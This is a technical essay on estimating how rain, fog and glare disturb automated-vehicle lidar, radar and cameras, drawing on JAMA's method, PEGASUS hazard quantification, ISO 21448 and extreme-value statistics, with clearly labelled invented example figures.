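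Engineers use the columns to shorten the list of tests. If two causes act through the same mechanism, JAMA treats them as interchangeable, and engineers may test whichever is easier to reproduce, provided the range they test is at least as severe as anything in the ODD. JAMA requires tests of combined causes only where their mechanisms amplify each other.

In an annex, JAMA works through eleven disturbance mechanisms, five for radar and three each for lidar and cameras. For each one, the engineers describe the disturbance, build a physical model of it, and list the causes that change the model's parameters. They make the worst-case assumption in the next step, when they set a range for each cause, and then combine the result with a traffic situation.

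### Lidar and dark or shiny surfaces

A lidar misses an object in full view if the echo is too weak to stand out as a peak. According to JAMA, the strength of the reflection depends on three properties of the target:

reflection ∝ projected area × reflectivity × directivity.

The projected area is the size of the surface as seen from the sensor, the reflectivity is the share of light that the surface reflects, and the directivity describes how much of that reflected light goes towards the sensor. The black test cylinder fixes all three in the factory, but they vary on the road.

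For cars, JAMA picks black vehicles because of their low diffuse reflectivity and vehicles with a mirror-like finish because of their directivity. Both are needed because either can be the worse case, depending on the angle. Matt black paint returns a weak signal from almost any angle, while a polished tailgate returns a very strong one when it faces the sensor squarely and hardly any when the car turns a little, as it does when it cuts in. JAMA also includes body shapes that few laser beams hit. It bases these choices on the physics of which surfaces return the least light, not on how common such cars are. An analyst who went by frequency might well have left out the mirror finish.

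For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, JAMA concentrates on clothing, which makes up most of the reflecting area. It selects plant materials such as cotton, animal materials such as leather, and artificial materials such as synthetic fibres and reflective fabric. For body size, it judges the relatively small build of Japanese people to be the worst case, though this may be closer to a national average than to an extreme. In one of the radar examples, JAMA uses adults and children of average build.

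JAMA uses counts only to choose which fallen objects to consider. A survey by the motorway operator NEXCO Central Japan found 25,400 items of plastic, vinyl and fabric, 8,900 car parts, 6,900 pieces of timber, 6,900 dead animals and 17,400 other objects. JAMA judges that a car can drive over a blanket without much harm, so it skips the most common group and chooses tyres, leaving timber for a later step. The counts include no information on how much light a tyre reflects.

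Whether a lidar detects a tyre on the road can depend more on the spacing of its beams than on how well the rubber reflects them. Suppose the beams are 0.2° apart vertically and the tyre lies flat and is 20 cm high (invented figures). At 50 m the beams are 17 cm apart, so at least one must hit the tyre. At 100 m they are 35 cm apart and may pass above and below it. If they do, a more reflective tyre would be missed too, so an assumption about reflectance alone would not cover this case.

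### Lidar in the rain

Raindrops weaken the echo from the target and return echoes of their own. In light rain, the small peaks from the drops stay below the detection threshold. As the rain gets heavier, the target's peak shrinks and the drops' peaks grow, until the lidar reports points in mid-air and loses the target behind them. JAMA gives one equation for the power received from the drops and one for the power received from the target:

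P_rain(R) = P_TX · (A_RX / R²) · ρ · T

P_target(R) = P_TX · (A_RX / R²) · γ · cos ψ · T

P_TX is the transmitted power, A_RX the area of the receiver and R the distance. T is the transmittance, the share of the light that gets through the rain. ρ is how strongly the drops scatter light back, which depends on the rain and on the lidar's beam width, pulse length and wavelength. γ is how strongly the target's surface reflects light toward the sensor, and ψ is the angle at which the light strikes that surface. False points appear when P_rain exceeds P_target.

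If the drops and the target are at the same distance, almost all the terms cancel and the condition becomes ρ > γ · cos ψ. But the false points lie closer to the sensor than the target, so the inverse-square law makes the drops' echoes relatively stronger. If rain removes 0.4% of the light per metre (an invented figure), 45% of the light is left after travelling 100 m out and back. Drops at 5 m then need to scatter only about 0.1% as strongly as the target at 100 m to produce an equal echo. This loss of light alone would cut the lidar's range from 100 m to about 74 m.

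Most of the other parameters in the two equations belong to the target or the lidar, so JAMA only has to set a range for the rain itself. It uses an intensity of 50 mm per hour, with drop sizes and fall speeds measured at a large Japanese rain facility. The drop sizes matter because the same 50 mm can fall as many small drops or fewer large ones, which scatter light differently. The equations come from physics and the drop sizes from measurement, but the intensity is a setting of the test equipment. A facility can produce such rain on any day, which is practical for testing, but this doesn't show how often it falls on a road.

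The test's 50 mm per hour is well above the 7.6 mm per hour at which heavy rain begins in the test robot's analysis sheet, but it may still be too mild for short cloudbursts. Weather stations often report hourly totals, while a lidar is affected by the rain falling at that moment. Five minutes of rain at 120 mm per hour in an otherwise dry hour is recorded as 10 mm. An analyst who compares the 50 mm with hourly records would count that hour as harmless, although for five minutes the rain was more than twice as heavy as in the test.

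### Cameras in fog

Fog, rain and snow blur outlines and reduce contrast. For the contrast, JAMA uses Koschmieder's law in its full form:

L = L₀ · e^(−σd) + L_f · (1 − e^(−σd)).

L₀ is the true luminance of the object, L_f is the luminance of the fog behind it, and d is the distance. The extinction coefficient σ measures how quickly the fog weakens light. The first term is the object's own light, which fades with distance, and the second is the light that the fog scatters into the camera. Subtracting L_f from both sides gives L − L_f = (L₀ − L_f) · e^(−σd), so the difference in luminance between the object and the background shrinks by the factor e^(−σd).

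The visibility V is the distance at which this factor has fallen to a threshold ε₀:

V = (1/σ) · ln(1/ε₀).

JAMA notes that people use both 0.02 and 0.05 for ε₀, which gives V = 3.912/σ or V = 2.996/σ. Standard visibility meters use 5%, as did the calculations in the first section, which is why their exponent contains a 3. In fog with a stated visibility of 50 m, the invented camera from that section detects the pedestrian at 27 m under the 5% definition and at 21 m under the 2% definition. The maximum speed that still allows a stop under the test robot's formula falls from about 38 to 31 km/h. Anyone who combines a limit from one source with fog records from another needs to check which definition each one used.

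For the object, JAMA assumes the worst background. It gives the target the same colour as the road behind it, black or grey for asphalt and concrete and white for snow. Solving the law for distance shows how strongly this affects the result. With a true contrast C₀ and a smallest usable contrast C_min, the camera's range is

d = (V/3) · ln(C₀/C_min).

If C_min is again 0.1, a pedestrian with a contrast of 0.5 is visible at 27 m in this fog, and one with a contrast of 0.2 at only 12 m. At a contrast of 0.1, the range is zero, however thin the fog. A perfect match between target and background, the physical extreme, would therefore make the fog assumption irrelevant. In a real test, shadows, edges and lamps preserve some contrast, and the result depends on how much contrast the engineers leave.

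JAMA found only qualitative descriptions of the blur and no equation, so it uses the same parameters for blur as for contrast. It distinguishes fog over the whole image from a patch around the target and from a bank or spray along the lane. It also lists how fast the disturbance changes and how long it lasts, which covers a fog bank that thickens within seconds. A scale from light to heavy fog leaves that case out.

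JAMA's treatment of rain is weaker for cameras. It assigns drops on the camera's cover to a different mechanism, refraction, and treats them and rain in the air as mutually exclusive to keep the evaluation systematic. It acknowledges that both can occur at once, and in real rain they usually will, unless a wiper or an air jet keeps the cover clear.

### Cameras and lidar in glare

A camera can distinguish brightness only within a limited range. Everything brighter comes out plain white, and a vehicle in that part of the image disappears. JAMA models the value of a pixel as

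pixel value = luminance × R_t × G × W_g × E × K,

where R_t is the exposure time and G the gain. The other three factors, for white balance, photoelectric conversion and the colour filter, are properties of the camera. The camera averages the pixel values in a metering area of the previous frame and adjusts the exposure for the next one. A pixel turns white if its luminance exceeds the saturation threshold that results from this exposure.

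A tunnel exit shows why the correction can fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tunnel has a luminance of 50 cd/m², the sunlit scene outside has 25,000 cd/m², and pixels saturate at 20 times the average that the camera measures. The saturation threshold in the tunnel is then 1,000 cd/m², and the exit appears white. If the exit fills 2% of the metering area, the average rises only a little, because saturated pixels count no higher than the threshold. The threshold settles at about 1,600 cd/m², and a lorry outside stays invisible. If the exit fills 5%, the threshold rises far enough to show the scene outside, but this takes 26 frames, or nearly a second at 30 frames per second. Cameras that combine several exposures do better. In this example, the size of the bright area matters as much as its brightness, so a worst-case assumption that specifies only "the brightest sun" would be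 incomplete.

JAMA groups the causes into the camera's own settings, the surroundings (sunlight, headlights, reflections from a wet road) and the target, which may shine or carry lamps. It names brightness and the sun's elevation among the factors whose ranges should come from environmental data. An analyst can calculate much of the data for the sun from astronomy. At 35° north, close to Tokyo's latitude, the sun is less than 10° above the horizon for about 98 minutes of a day in March or September, or 6.8% of the time. If glare also requires the sun to be within 15° of the driving direction, and roads run evenly in all directions, the figure falls to 0.57%. With clear skies half the time, the occurrence probability is about 0.3%. The 10° and 15° limits and the cloud cover are invented, and the figure would be much higher for a commuter who drives east in the morning and west in the evening.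 Even so, glare is the only one of the four conditions whose occurrence probability an analyst could estimate without years of measurements.

Sunlight also disturbs lidar because it contains the infrared wavelengths that lidar uses. Strong light saturates the detector, and weaker light hides faint echoes in noise. Sunlight can also reflect inside the housing onto the detector and cause ghost points. JAMA leaves these internal reflections out of the scenarios because they occur infrequently, which is hard to reconcile with ISO 21448, under which a hazard stays in the analysis however rare it is.

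### Where the values come from

JAMA allows the range of a perception disturbance to come from either a legal limit, such as the 50 m visibility below which authorities close a road, or the statistically probable range in environmental data. In practice, the values below come from more varied sources.

| Quantity | Value or range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility in fog | 50 m or more | Law: road closure |
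| Crosswind on motorways | Below 10 m/s | Law: no traffic restriction |
| Rain for the lidar tests | 50 mm per hour | Setting of a test facility |
| Radar reflection of a car seen from different angles | Large, medium and small values | Earlier research, because the geometry is too complex for one model |
| Speed of a pedestrian crossing in front of a radar | 5 to 8 km/h | Judgement |
| Sideways speed of a vehicle that cuts in | Up to 1.8 m/s | Observed traffic |

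The system need not handle visibility below 50 m because the road is legally closed then. This argument takes the place of an estimate of how often such fog occurs. It holds only if somebody notices the fog and closes the road in time, which is doubtful when a fog bank forms within minutes. It is also weaker on ordinary roads, where authorities regulate traffic less strictly. The assumed pedestrian speed of 5 km/h is open to doubt too, since an elderly person may walk more slowly and stay in the lane for longer.

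For a vehicle that cuts in, JAMA derives the range entirely from traffic data, following a 2022 study by Nakamura and colleagues. Measuring vehicles and fixed cameras record trajectories on Japanese motorways. The analysts extract every case in which a slower vehicle moves from the next lane into the gap ahead, at most 100 m away and with nothing in between. For each case, they record both vehicles' speeds, the distance between them and the highest sideways speed. The largest speed difference depended on the speed of the vehicle behind, and the speed difference was correlated with the distance, so the analysts estimate a joint distribution for speed difference and distance. The sideways speed was only weakly related to the other variables, so they treat it as independent and multiply its probability by the joint probability. Every combination whose probability exceeds a threshold counts as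 reasonably foreseeable.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one cut-in in 100 is at least as severe as some combination of speed difference and distance, that one in 50 reaches a certain sideways speed, and that both occur together in one in 5,000. This combination is foreseeable if the threshold is one in 10,000, but not if it is one in 1,000. A car that meets five cut-ins an hour and drives 400 hours a year would encounter it every two and a half years, and a fleet of a million such cars would encounter it 400,000 times a year. JAMA bases the threshold on considerations such as social acceptability, so the method still requires judgement, but the data reduce that judgement to one number that others can see and dispute.

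Nothing comparable supports the choice of 50 mm of rain per hour or the choice of clothing. The physical models can show which parameters matter, in which direction conditions get worse, and at which value a particular sensor fails. But the equation for raindrops is equally valid at 5 and at 150 mm per hour, so it gives no reason to stop at 50. JAMA requires the tested range to cover the ODD, but the manufacturer specifies the ODD and still has to decide how much rain to include. Physical completeness therefore determines which parameters to list, which is an advantage over lists of weather types, but it does not determine their values.

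Even the list is complete only for causes that can be derived from physics. JAMA says that no single definitive method exists for the recognition software behind a camera, and it uses classical image processing as an example. A neural network can miss a person in a good image because its training data contained nobody in such a pose. The camera matrices have a column for objects missing from the training data, but no optical model predicts which objects those are. Zhu's objection from the first section also applies here, because a condition can expose a weakness of the system without any parameter being extreme.

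JAMA checked its traffic scenarios against about a million Japanese accident records and reports that they cover 99.89%. The remaining records had too little detail to classify, so the figure partly reflects how complete the records are. The check concerned how vehicles moved. A similar check for sensors would need records of what each sensor received before an accident and of the rain, fog or light at the time, and JAMA notes that public data often lack the causes of perception errors.

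Reichenbächer and colleagues concluded from ISO 21448 that manufacturers must know how probable the known hazardous scenarios are. JAMA's method supplies such a probability for cut-ins. An analyst could apply the same steps to rain, fog and glare, using weather records and driving logs to estimate how often each intensity occurs, check which factors occur together, and set a threshold. The second step would need particular care, because heavy rain brings poor light, wet roads and slower traffic.

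## A highway pilot and how often a dangerous condition occurs

JAMA's engineers estimated how often vehicles cut in, but took their rain intensity from a test facility. Researchers in the German PEGASUS project proposed a way to also estimate the probability that a weather condition occurs together with traffic that makes it dangerous. *Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving* (Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues, 2020) describes the method using the example of the Highway-Chauffeur, a conceptual system that drives a car on German motorways at up to 130 km/h. It changes lanes, follows other vehicles through stop-and-go traffic and brakes in an emergency. The driver need not watch the road, but must be able to take over within a set time.

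The Highway-Chauffeur's ODD excludes roadworks, entering and leaving the motorway, and extreme weather. *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing of automated driving functions* (Hungar, 2018) describes a PEGASUS highway pilot that has the same top speed as the Highway-Chauffeur and operates in "ordinary weather conditions". Neither description of the weather specifies a visibility or a rain intensity, so the worst case to assume is still undefined. Knowing how often each condition occurs would help to define it.

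### From a hazard to its triggering conditions

Kramer and colleagues do not rely on accident records, because human drivers' crashes reveal little about sensors. For example, a metal crash barrier can produce a radar echo that looks like an obstacle, but no human driver crashes for that reason. They also warn that the danger can rise suddenly at particular values of an influencing factor, because software makes discrete decisions at thresholds that are only partly known. This supports Zhu's point that a condition can be dangerous even when no factor has an extreme value.

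The analysts first model how information passes between the system's components. They then combine each basic traffic situation with each basic manoeuvre, such as following or changing lanes, and use a list of keywords to find ways the manoeuvre could go wrong, a technique from the chemical industry of the 1970s. For example, applying "too late" to braking might give the hazard that the car brakes too late for a slower vehicle that has cut in. The analysts apply the keywords again to each component's input, computation and output, and note which surrounding conditions could cause each error. They also rate how well a human driver would cope with each condition, since one that is just as hard for people arguably adds no new kind of risk.

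Next they draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of causes behind it. Ordinary fault trees contain faults inside the system. Kramer and colleagues add gates that let a weakness take effect only while a certain condition is present, so a lidar's weakness in fog matters only when there is fog. The analysts then remove everything except the environmental conditions, which leaves the smallest combinations of conditions that are enough for the hazard to occur.

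In one resulting scenario, the car is driving in fog, which impairs the lidar. The car then enters a tunnel, where poor light impairs the cameras, and a much slower car cuts in from the left, outside the front radar's field of view. An assumption about fog density alone would not describe this danger, because moderate fog may be enough to cause it once the cameras have failed.

### From the conditions to a probability

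Let H be the hazard and Z the traffic situation, here a cut-in by a slower car. Each condition i has a probability e_i and an error rate μ_i, the probability that it actually causes the sensor error when it is present. Kramer and colleagues estimate the probability of the hazardous scenario by

P(H and Z) ≤ P(Z) · Σ_j Π_i (μ_i · e_i),

where the product runs over the conditions in one combination and the sum over all combinations. The e_i should come from data that represent the ODD. Where there are none, analysts use upper bounds from catalogues or expert judgement. They set an unknown error rate to 1, which amounts to assuming that the condition always causes the error.

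All numbers in this example are invented. A slower car cuts in from the left 0.1 times per hour, and two combinations of conditions can make the system miss it.

| Combination | Occurrence probabilities | Product with all error rates at 1 | Error rates after testing | Product after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and tunnel entrance | 1% and 0.1% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 and 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Spray and low sun | 2% and 0.3% | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 and 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

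The first estimate is 0.1 × 7 × 10⁻⁵ = 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the tests reduce it to 5 × 10⁻⁸. Kramer and colleagues sort such results into four classes, E1 to E4, with limits of, for instance, up to 10⁻⁷ per hour, up to 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻³, and above. These labels are easy to confuse with the exposure classes of ISO 26262. In the example, the tests move the scenario from E2 to E1.

The developers then use a table that combines the class with the severity of the harm to determine whether they have to reduce the risk, and how strongly. The table leaves out controllability because the passengers have hardly any control over the car. To reduce the risk, the developers can add redundant sensors, restrict the ODD or make the car drive more defensively, and better road infrastructure can help in the long run. Such measures may create new hazards and can require repeating the whole analysis, whereas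 a better estimate of fog frequency only changes the calculation.

Analysts can also use the formula in reverse to find how often the sensors may fail. If a regulator allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for this scenario and the analysts split the allowance equally, each combination could contribute 10⁻⁷ / (2 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷. Lidar and camera could then both fail in 5% of the cut-ins that happen in fog at a tunnel entrance, but in only 0.8% of those in spray and low sun. An analyst who overestimated the frequency of the fog tenfold would demand 0.5% instead of 5%, and the developers would have to pay to meet that stricter limit.

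The estimate is an upper bound only if the conditions occur independently of each other, but mountain tunnels may well lie in foggy places. The unit of e_i also matters. Kramer and colleagues define it as a probability per hour of driving, but two conditions that occur in the same hour need not occur at the same moment. If 3% of driving hours include some fog and half include a tunnel entrance (again, invented figures), 1.5% of hours include both. In the table, which uses shares of time, both are present only 0.001% of the time. Multiplying hourly probabilities is cautious, but here it would overstate the risk 1,500-fold.

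Kramer and colleagues explain the calculation without measured frequencies for fog or tunnels. They refer to a German project report, *Identifikation und Quantifizierung von Automationsrisiken für hochautomatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (Böde, Büker and colleagues, 2019), for further examples of the steps.

### A false assumption as a cause

Designers also make unwritten assumptions about the system's surroundings. In *Performing a More Realistic and Complete Safety Analysis*, Ulfat-Bunyadi, Hatebur and Heisel (2017) propose writing these assumptions down and entering each one in the fault tree as a possible cause, with its own probability of being false.

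The first example is a Lufthansa A320 that ran off the end of a waterlogged runway in Warsaw, causing injuries and deaths. The plane's control system was supposed to allow reverse thrust only while the plane was moving on the runway, which it detected from the turning of the wheels. Aquaplaning kept the wheels from turning, so reverse thrust stayed off for up to nine seconds. The system behaved as specified, but its designers had wrongly assumed that the wheels would turn whenever the plane was moving on a runway.

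Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues find such assumptions by separating the quantity the designer cares about from the quantity the sensor measures. In Warsaw, these were the plane's movement and the turning of its wheels. For a camera, they might be a person on the road and a patch of contrast in the image, and the assumption would be that people stand out from the background.

Their worked example is an adaptive cruise control, which uses radar to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. A fault tree for unintended braking that contains only faults in the system gives a rate of 2.04 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The system also assumes that it can tell which lane the car is in from its estimate of the car's course, and which lane the vehicle ahead is in from that vehicle's measured position. In a curve, two cars driving close to the line between their lanes can seem to share a lane, and the system then brakes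 for a car that is not in its way. If each assumption is false at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the total rises to 2.02 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about a hundred times as high.

One of the authors chose these rates from his experience in the car industry. The example therefore shows how a forgotten assumption can dominate a total, but it does not measure how much this assumption affects real cruise controls. The cruise control in the example would fail any plausible target. For the second-strictest safety level, ASIL C, ISO 26262 requires random hardware failures to stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues would allow another 10⁻⁷ per hour for the environment, and the cruise control exceeds the combined limit by a factor of about a thousand. The developers would have to add a sensor or find another way to rely less on the assumption.

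The hardware calculation in ISO 26262 does not count environmental causes, so a manufacturer still needs a result without them. Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues get it from the same fault tree by setting the probability of an environmental cause to 1 if it causes a failure only in combination with a fault, and to 0 if it is enough on its own. For a camera that fails in rain, the first setting means assuming permanent rain and the second means ignoring rain.

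For the Highway-Chauffeur, one assumption might be that visibility never falls below 100 m while the system is driving. The cruise control's rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour combines how often the misleading curve occurs with how often the car then brakes. For fog, it makes sense to estimate these two numbers separately, because the first can come from weather records and the second from tests.

### When a condition may be left out

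A condition adds its occurrence probability times its conditional hazard rate to the total hazard rate. Analysts may therefore leave it out only if

occurrence probability < risk budget / conditional hazard rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that the budget is 10⁻⁸ hazardous behaviours per hour and the system shows 10⁻³ per hour in fog with visibility below 50 m. Such fog can then make up at most 10⁻⁵ of operating time, which is about five minutes in a year of continuous operation, or 14 seconds a year for a private car driven 400 hours annually. The table applies the same budget to other hazard rates. Its last column shows how long observers would have to watch without seeing the condition once, as explained in the calculation below the table.

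| Conditional hazard rate | Highest occurrence probability | In a year of continuous operation | Hours without a sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 10⁻³ | 8.8 hours | 3,000 |
| 10⁻³ per hour | 10⁻⁵ | 5 minutes | 300,000 |
| 10⁻¹ per hour | 10⁻⁷ | 3 seconds | 30 million |

A condition just below the limit uses almost the whole budget, so analysts who want to leave out ten conditions must give each a tenth of it. They also need a conditional hazard rate for weather the system was never built for, which often nobody has measured. If they cautiously assume 10⁻¹ per hour, almost no weather is rare enough to ignore.

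This test still applies when extreme weather is excluded from the ODD, because the car may fail to recognise such weather. As an invented example, if extreme fog is present 0.1% of the time and the car recognises it in 98% of cases, the car still drives in such fog 0.002% of the time, which is twice the limit.

To show that a condition is rare enough, observers have to watch for many hours without seeing it. If its true occurrence probability is p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent hours is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n hours without a sighting, observers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 hours, which is 34 years at one weather station or a year's driving by 750 private cars.

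But neighbouring hours are not independent, because fog present at six is often still there at seven. Counting episodes is safer. If an episode lasts D hours on average, the bound becomes 3D/n. The observers need 1.8 million hours for six-hour fogs and 25,000 for five-minute cloudbursts. Adding cars does not help much if they all drive in the same city, because they meet the same fog on the same morning.

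ISO 21448 has the same rule for test drives without hazardous behaviour. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* gives it as

required driving = −ln(α) / acceptable rate,

where α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous. With α = 0.05 the numerator is 3. The rule assumes a Poisson process, in which events are independent and occur at a constant average rate. If one event happens, the system fails the test, and the testers may not simply drive on until the average looks better. They could decide beforehand to tolerate one event, but the 3 then becomes 4.7. There is also a trap in the notation, because ISO uses α for the confidence. Anyone who puts 0.95 into the formula above instead of 0.05 gets a test that is 58 times too short.

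A direct test of the illustrative budget would take 300 million hours. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes a shorter method, which ISO also includes in an annex. The analysts estimate the frequency of the trigger and the hazard rate given the trigger separately, each with its own confidence level, and add up the two chances of error. For 95% confidence overall, they can use 97.5% for each estimate, which raises the factor of 3 to 3.7. In the fog example, they need about 370,000 hours of observation in which the fog does not occur and 3,700 hours of driving in the fog without hazardous behaviour. This is far less than the direct test requires, but it covers only this one condition, and the test fog has to resemble the fog on the road.

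### Return periods and weather records

Meteorologists usually describe rare weather by its return period, the average time between two occurrences. At a given place, rain with a return period of 100 years has a 1% chance of occurring in any one year and a 14% chance of occurring at least once in 15 years, a plausible lifetime for a car. An analyst calculates the occurrence probability by dividing the duration of the event by its return period. An event that lasts one hour and has a return period of ten years has a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, slightly above the limit of 10⁻⁵, so the analyst cannot ignore it. A five-minute cloudburst reaches the limit if it occurs about once a year.

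Few records are long enough to count such events, so statisticians extrapolate. A common method is to take the highest value of each year and fit a generalised extreme value distribution to these maxima. The value with a return period of T years is then

x_T = m + (s/ξ) · [(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1],

where m describes the level of the yearly maxima, s their spread and ξ the shape of the tail. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes x_T = m − s · ln(−ln(1 − 1/T)). A positive ξ means that very high values are more likely. (Another method uses all values above a high threshold, which yields more data from the same record.) For fog, an analyst can use the extinction coefficient, which is highest when visibility is lowest.

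Suppose that the yearly maxima of five-minute rain intensity have m = 60 mm per hour and s = 15 mm per hour, both invented. Rain would then exceed 50 mm per hour, the intensity in JAMA's lidar tests, in six years out of seven. The higher values depend on ξ:

| Return period | Rain intensity if ξ = 0 | Rain intensity if ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 94 mm per hour | 103 mm per hour |
| 100 years | 129 mm per hour | 173 mm per hour |
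| 1,000 years | 164 mm per hour | 284 mm per hour |

Thirty yearly maxima are rarely enough to tell whether ξ is 0 or 0.2. The difference hardly matters for the ten-year value, but the two estimates of the thousand-year value differ by more than 70%. Instruments also tend to fail in the worst weather, so the most important values may be missing from the record.

The method also assumes that the climate stays the same. If m and s both rose by 10%, rain of 94 mm per hour would have a return period of six years instead of ten. The method can also overestimate how often a condition occurs, for instance where cleaner air has made fog less frequent since the record began. An analyst can let m change with time, but then has to estimate the trend from the same few maxima.

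The third weakness is the distance between the station and the road. Many stations stand at airports, on open, level ground, while a motorway can cross a river valley where fog collects. If a tenth of a route has fog five times as often as the station, and the rest has it as often as the station, the average over the route is 1.4 times the station's figure, which is a tolerable error. But the densest fog may form only in the valley, and then 34 years of station records without a sighting would be no evidence about the road. Stations also don't measure the spray behind lorries.

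Finally, weather records count all hours of the day equally, while the occurrence probability depends on when the system drives. Suppose there is fog 4% of the time between five and nine in the morning and 0.25% of the time otherwise. The average over the whole day is 0.9%, but a commuter who does half of their driving in those four hours is in fog 2.1% of the time. (These figures, like those for the valley, are invented.)

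*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* lists extreme value analysis among ten ways to shorten test drives. It gives the method the highest rating for quantifiability, but ratings from negative to positive for validity. The authors call these ratings subjective.

### Conditional probabilities in ISO 21448

A probability of fog is only the first link in a chain that ends with an injury. An annex of ISO 21448 shows how to get from an acceptable rate of harm, A, to an acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour, R:

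A = R · P(E|HB) · P(C|E) · P(S|C).

HB is the hazardous behaviour. The three factors are the probability that the behaviour happens in a situation where it can do harm, the probability that nobody can then control it, and the probability that harm of a given severity follows. R is A divided by the product of these three factors. Putze and colleagues raise three objections.

The first concerns the conditions behind the vertical bars. Each factor should be conditional on all the earlier steps, so the last should be the probability of harm given C, E and the hazardous behaviour together. As an example with invented values, suppose a car sometimes brakes for no reason, A is 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, and each factor is 0.1. The acceptable rate of false braking is then 10⁻⁴ per hour. But if nearly all false braking happens in fog, where following drivers react late and hit harder, the second factor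 may be 0.5 and the third 0.2. The acceptable rate then falls to 10⁻⁵ per hour, a tenth of the first result. An analyst who takes the factors from average traffic would miss this difference.

Putze and colleagues also object that the annex treats one hazardous behaviour as the only source of a harm. In their example, plates of ice lie on the roof of a lorry. The automated car may fail to recognise them and follow too closely, or it may detect them falling and swerve badly. Both behaviours can end with ice hitting the car, so the acceptable rate has to be divided between them.

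Their third objection is that the annex treats the three factors as known from field data, as if they were the same for every system. But a system that works only behind another vehicle, or only in traffic jams, will have a lorry in front of it more often than an unrestricted one. Even a preference for motorways changes this probability. The same is true of weather, as in the example of the commuter in the fog.

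In their own version, they start with the triggering condition and add up all known chains:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B|T) · P(E|B,T) · P(H|E,B,T).

T is the triggering condition, B the hazardous behaviour, E the hazardous event and H the harm. The first two factors are close to the occurrence probability and conditional hazard rate used above, and the last two extend the chain to the harm. Because chains can overlap, the sum may overstate the total, and a more exact formula requires more validation. The bound holds only if all harm arises through chains the analysts have identified, so it does not cover an unknown triggering condition. Putze and colleagues leave open how to obtain the individual probabilities.

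### Failure rates for perception

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this open question in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*. They start from an acceptable risk of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which an earlier thesis derived from US accident rates, and divide it among distances from the car. Using recorded motorway traffic and a standard model of safe following distances, they simulate what happens if the system misses the vehicle ahead for one second. Misses at close range lead to collisions more often, so the limit on them is stricter.

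| Distance to the missed vehicle | Acceptable misses per hour |
|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 25–50 m | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 75–100 m | 8.23 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 175–200 m | 1.56 × 10⁻³ |

They also limit measurement errors. If a car driving at 130 km/h is behind one driving at 80 km/h, and a collision at a speed difference of up to 50 km/h counts as acceptable, the system may misjudge the distance by at most 17 m and the speed by about 10 km/h.

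A developer can use these limits far more easily than a general target for the vehicle. But the calculation leaves out the triggering condition, the first factor in Putze and colleagues' chain, so the limits are averages over all weather. If fog were present 1% of the time and caused all the misses, the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour would permit 5.87 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour of fog. Applying the average limit to a test in fog would then be a hundred times too strict, and a test in clear weather would find none of the misses.

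The check of the method is not convincing either. Yu and colleagues further divided the limit for 25–50 m between a camera and a lidar and simulated the result 1,000 times on 5,793 images. They report a miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴, more than 20 times the limit, yet conclude that the system meets the requirement. Their counts (65 runs with one missed frame and 12 with two) give about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is still too high. Both figures are also rates per frame, whereas the limit is per hour. At ten frames per second, 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per frame would mean a missed frame about every two hours.

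Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, calculate in the other direction, from failure rates to accidents. Their simulated car moves at random between eight states, which differ in whether the car is fast or slow, whether it is at an intersection or between two, and whether there is a hazard that requires braking. The rates of change between states come from recordings of human drivers. If the perception system at first overlooks one hazard in a thousand, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours is about 10⁻³, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If it overlooks one in ten thousand, the probability is a tenth of that. Popov and colleagues consider both failure rates very optimistic. They also assume that the system always notices the hazard after a short delay, which keeps the result low.

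Failures in deciding how to respond had a larger effect. With perfect perception and a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in the driving decisions, the probability of a serious accident rose to 0.012. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a probability per hazard and the other is a rate per hour. For human drivers, Popov and colleagues use an accident rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in Germany, while Yu and colleagues quote 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for German motorways. The two rates probably count different kinds of accident. Using one instead of the other as the risk budget would change the limit for leaving out a condition almost 70-fold, which is more than most errors in a fog record would change it.

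The model has only one type of hazard and no weather, but Popov and colleagues expect it could include thousands of operating conditions. Dense fog would need its own rate of onset, duration and failure probability. They warn that rare events give wide confidence intervals. A record with 100 episodes of dense fog gives a 95% confidence interval of 81 to 122 for the expected number, while a record with three gives 0.6 to 8.8, where the upper limit is about 14 times the lower. Popov and colleagues therefore vary each uncertain parameter over its plausible range, and advise developers to estimate precisely only those that noticeably change the accident probability.

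## Artificial rain and combined extremes in simulation

Analysts take the probability of heavy rain from weather records, but they usually have to measure the conditional hazard rate in artificial rain or in a simulator because they can't schedule natural heavy rain. Multiplying the two numbers is meaningful only if both apply to the same kind of rain.

### Nominal and measured rain

Operators of rain facilities set a nominal intensity through the water flow and the choice of nozzles, but the rain that falls can differ a lot from this setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) quotes measurements that the European project ROADVIEW made at two facilities, CARISSMA in Germany and PAVIN in France.

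| Facility | Nominal intensity (mm per hour) | Measured mean (mm per hour) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
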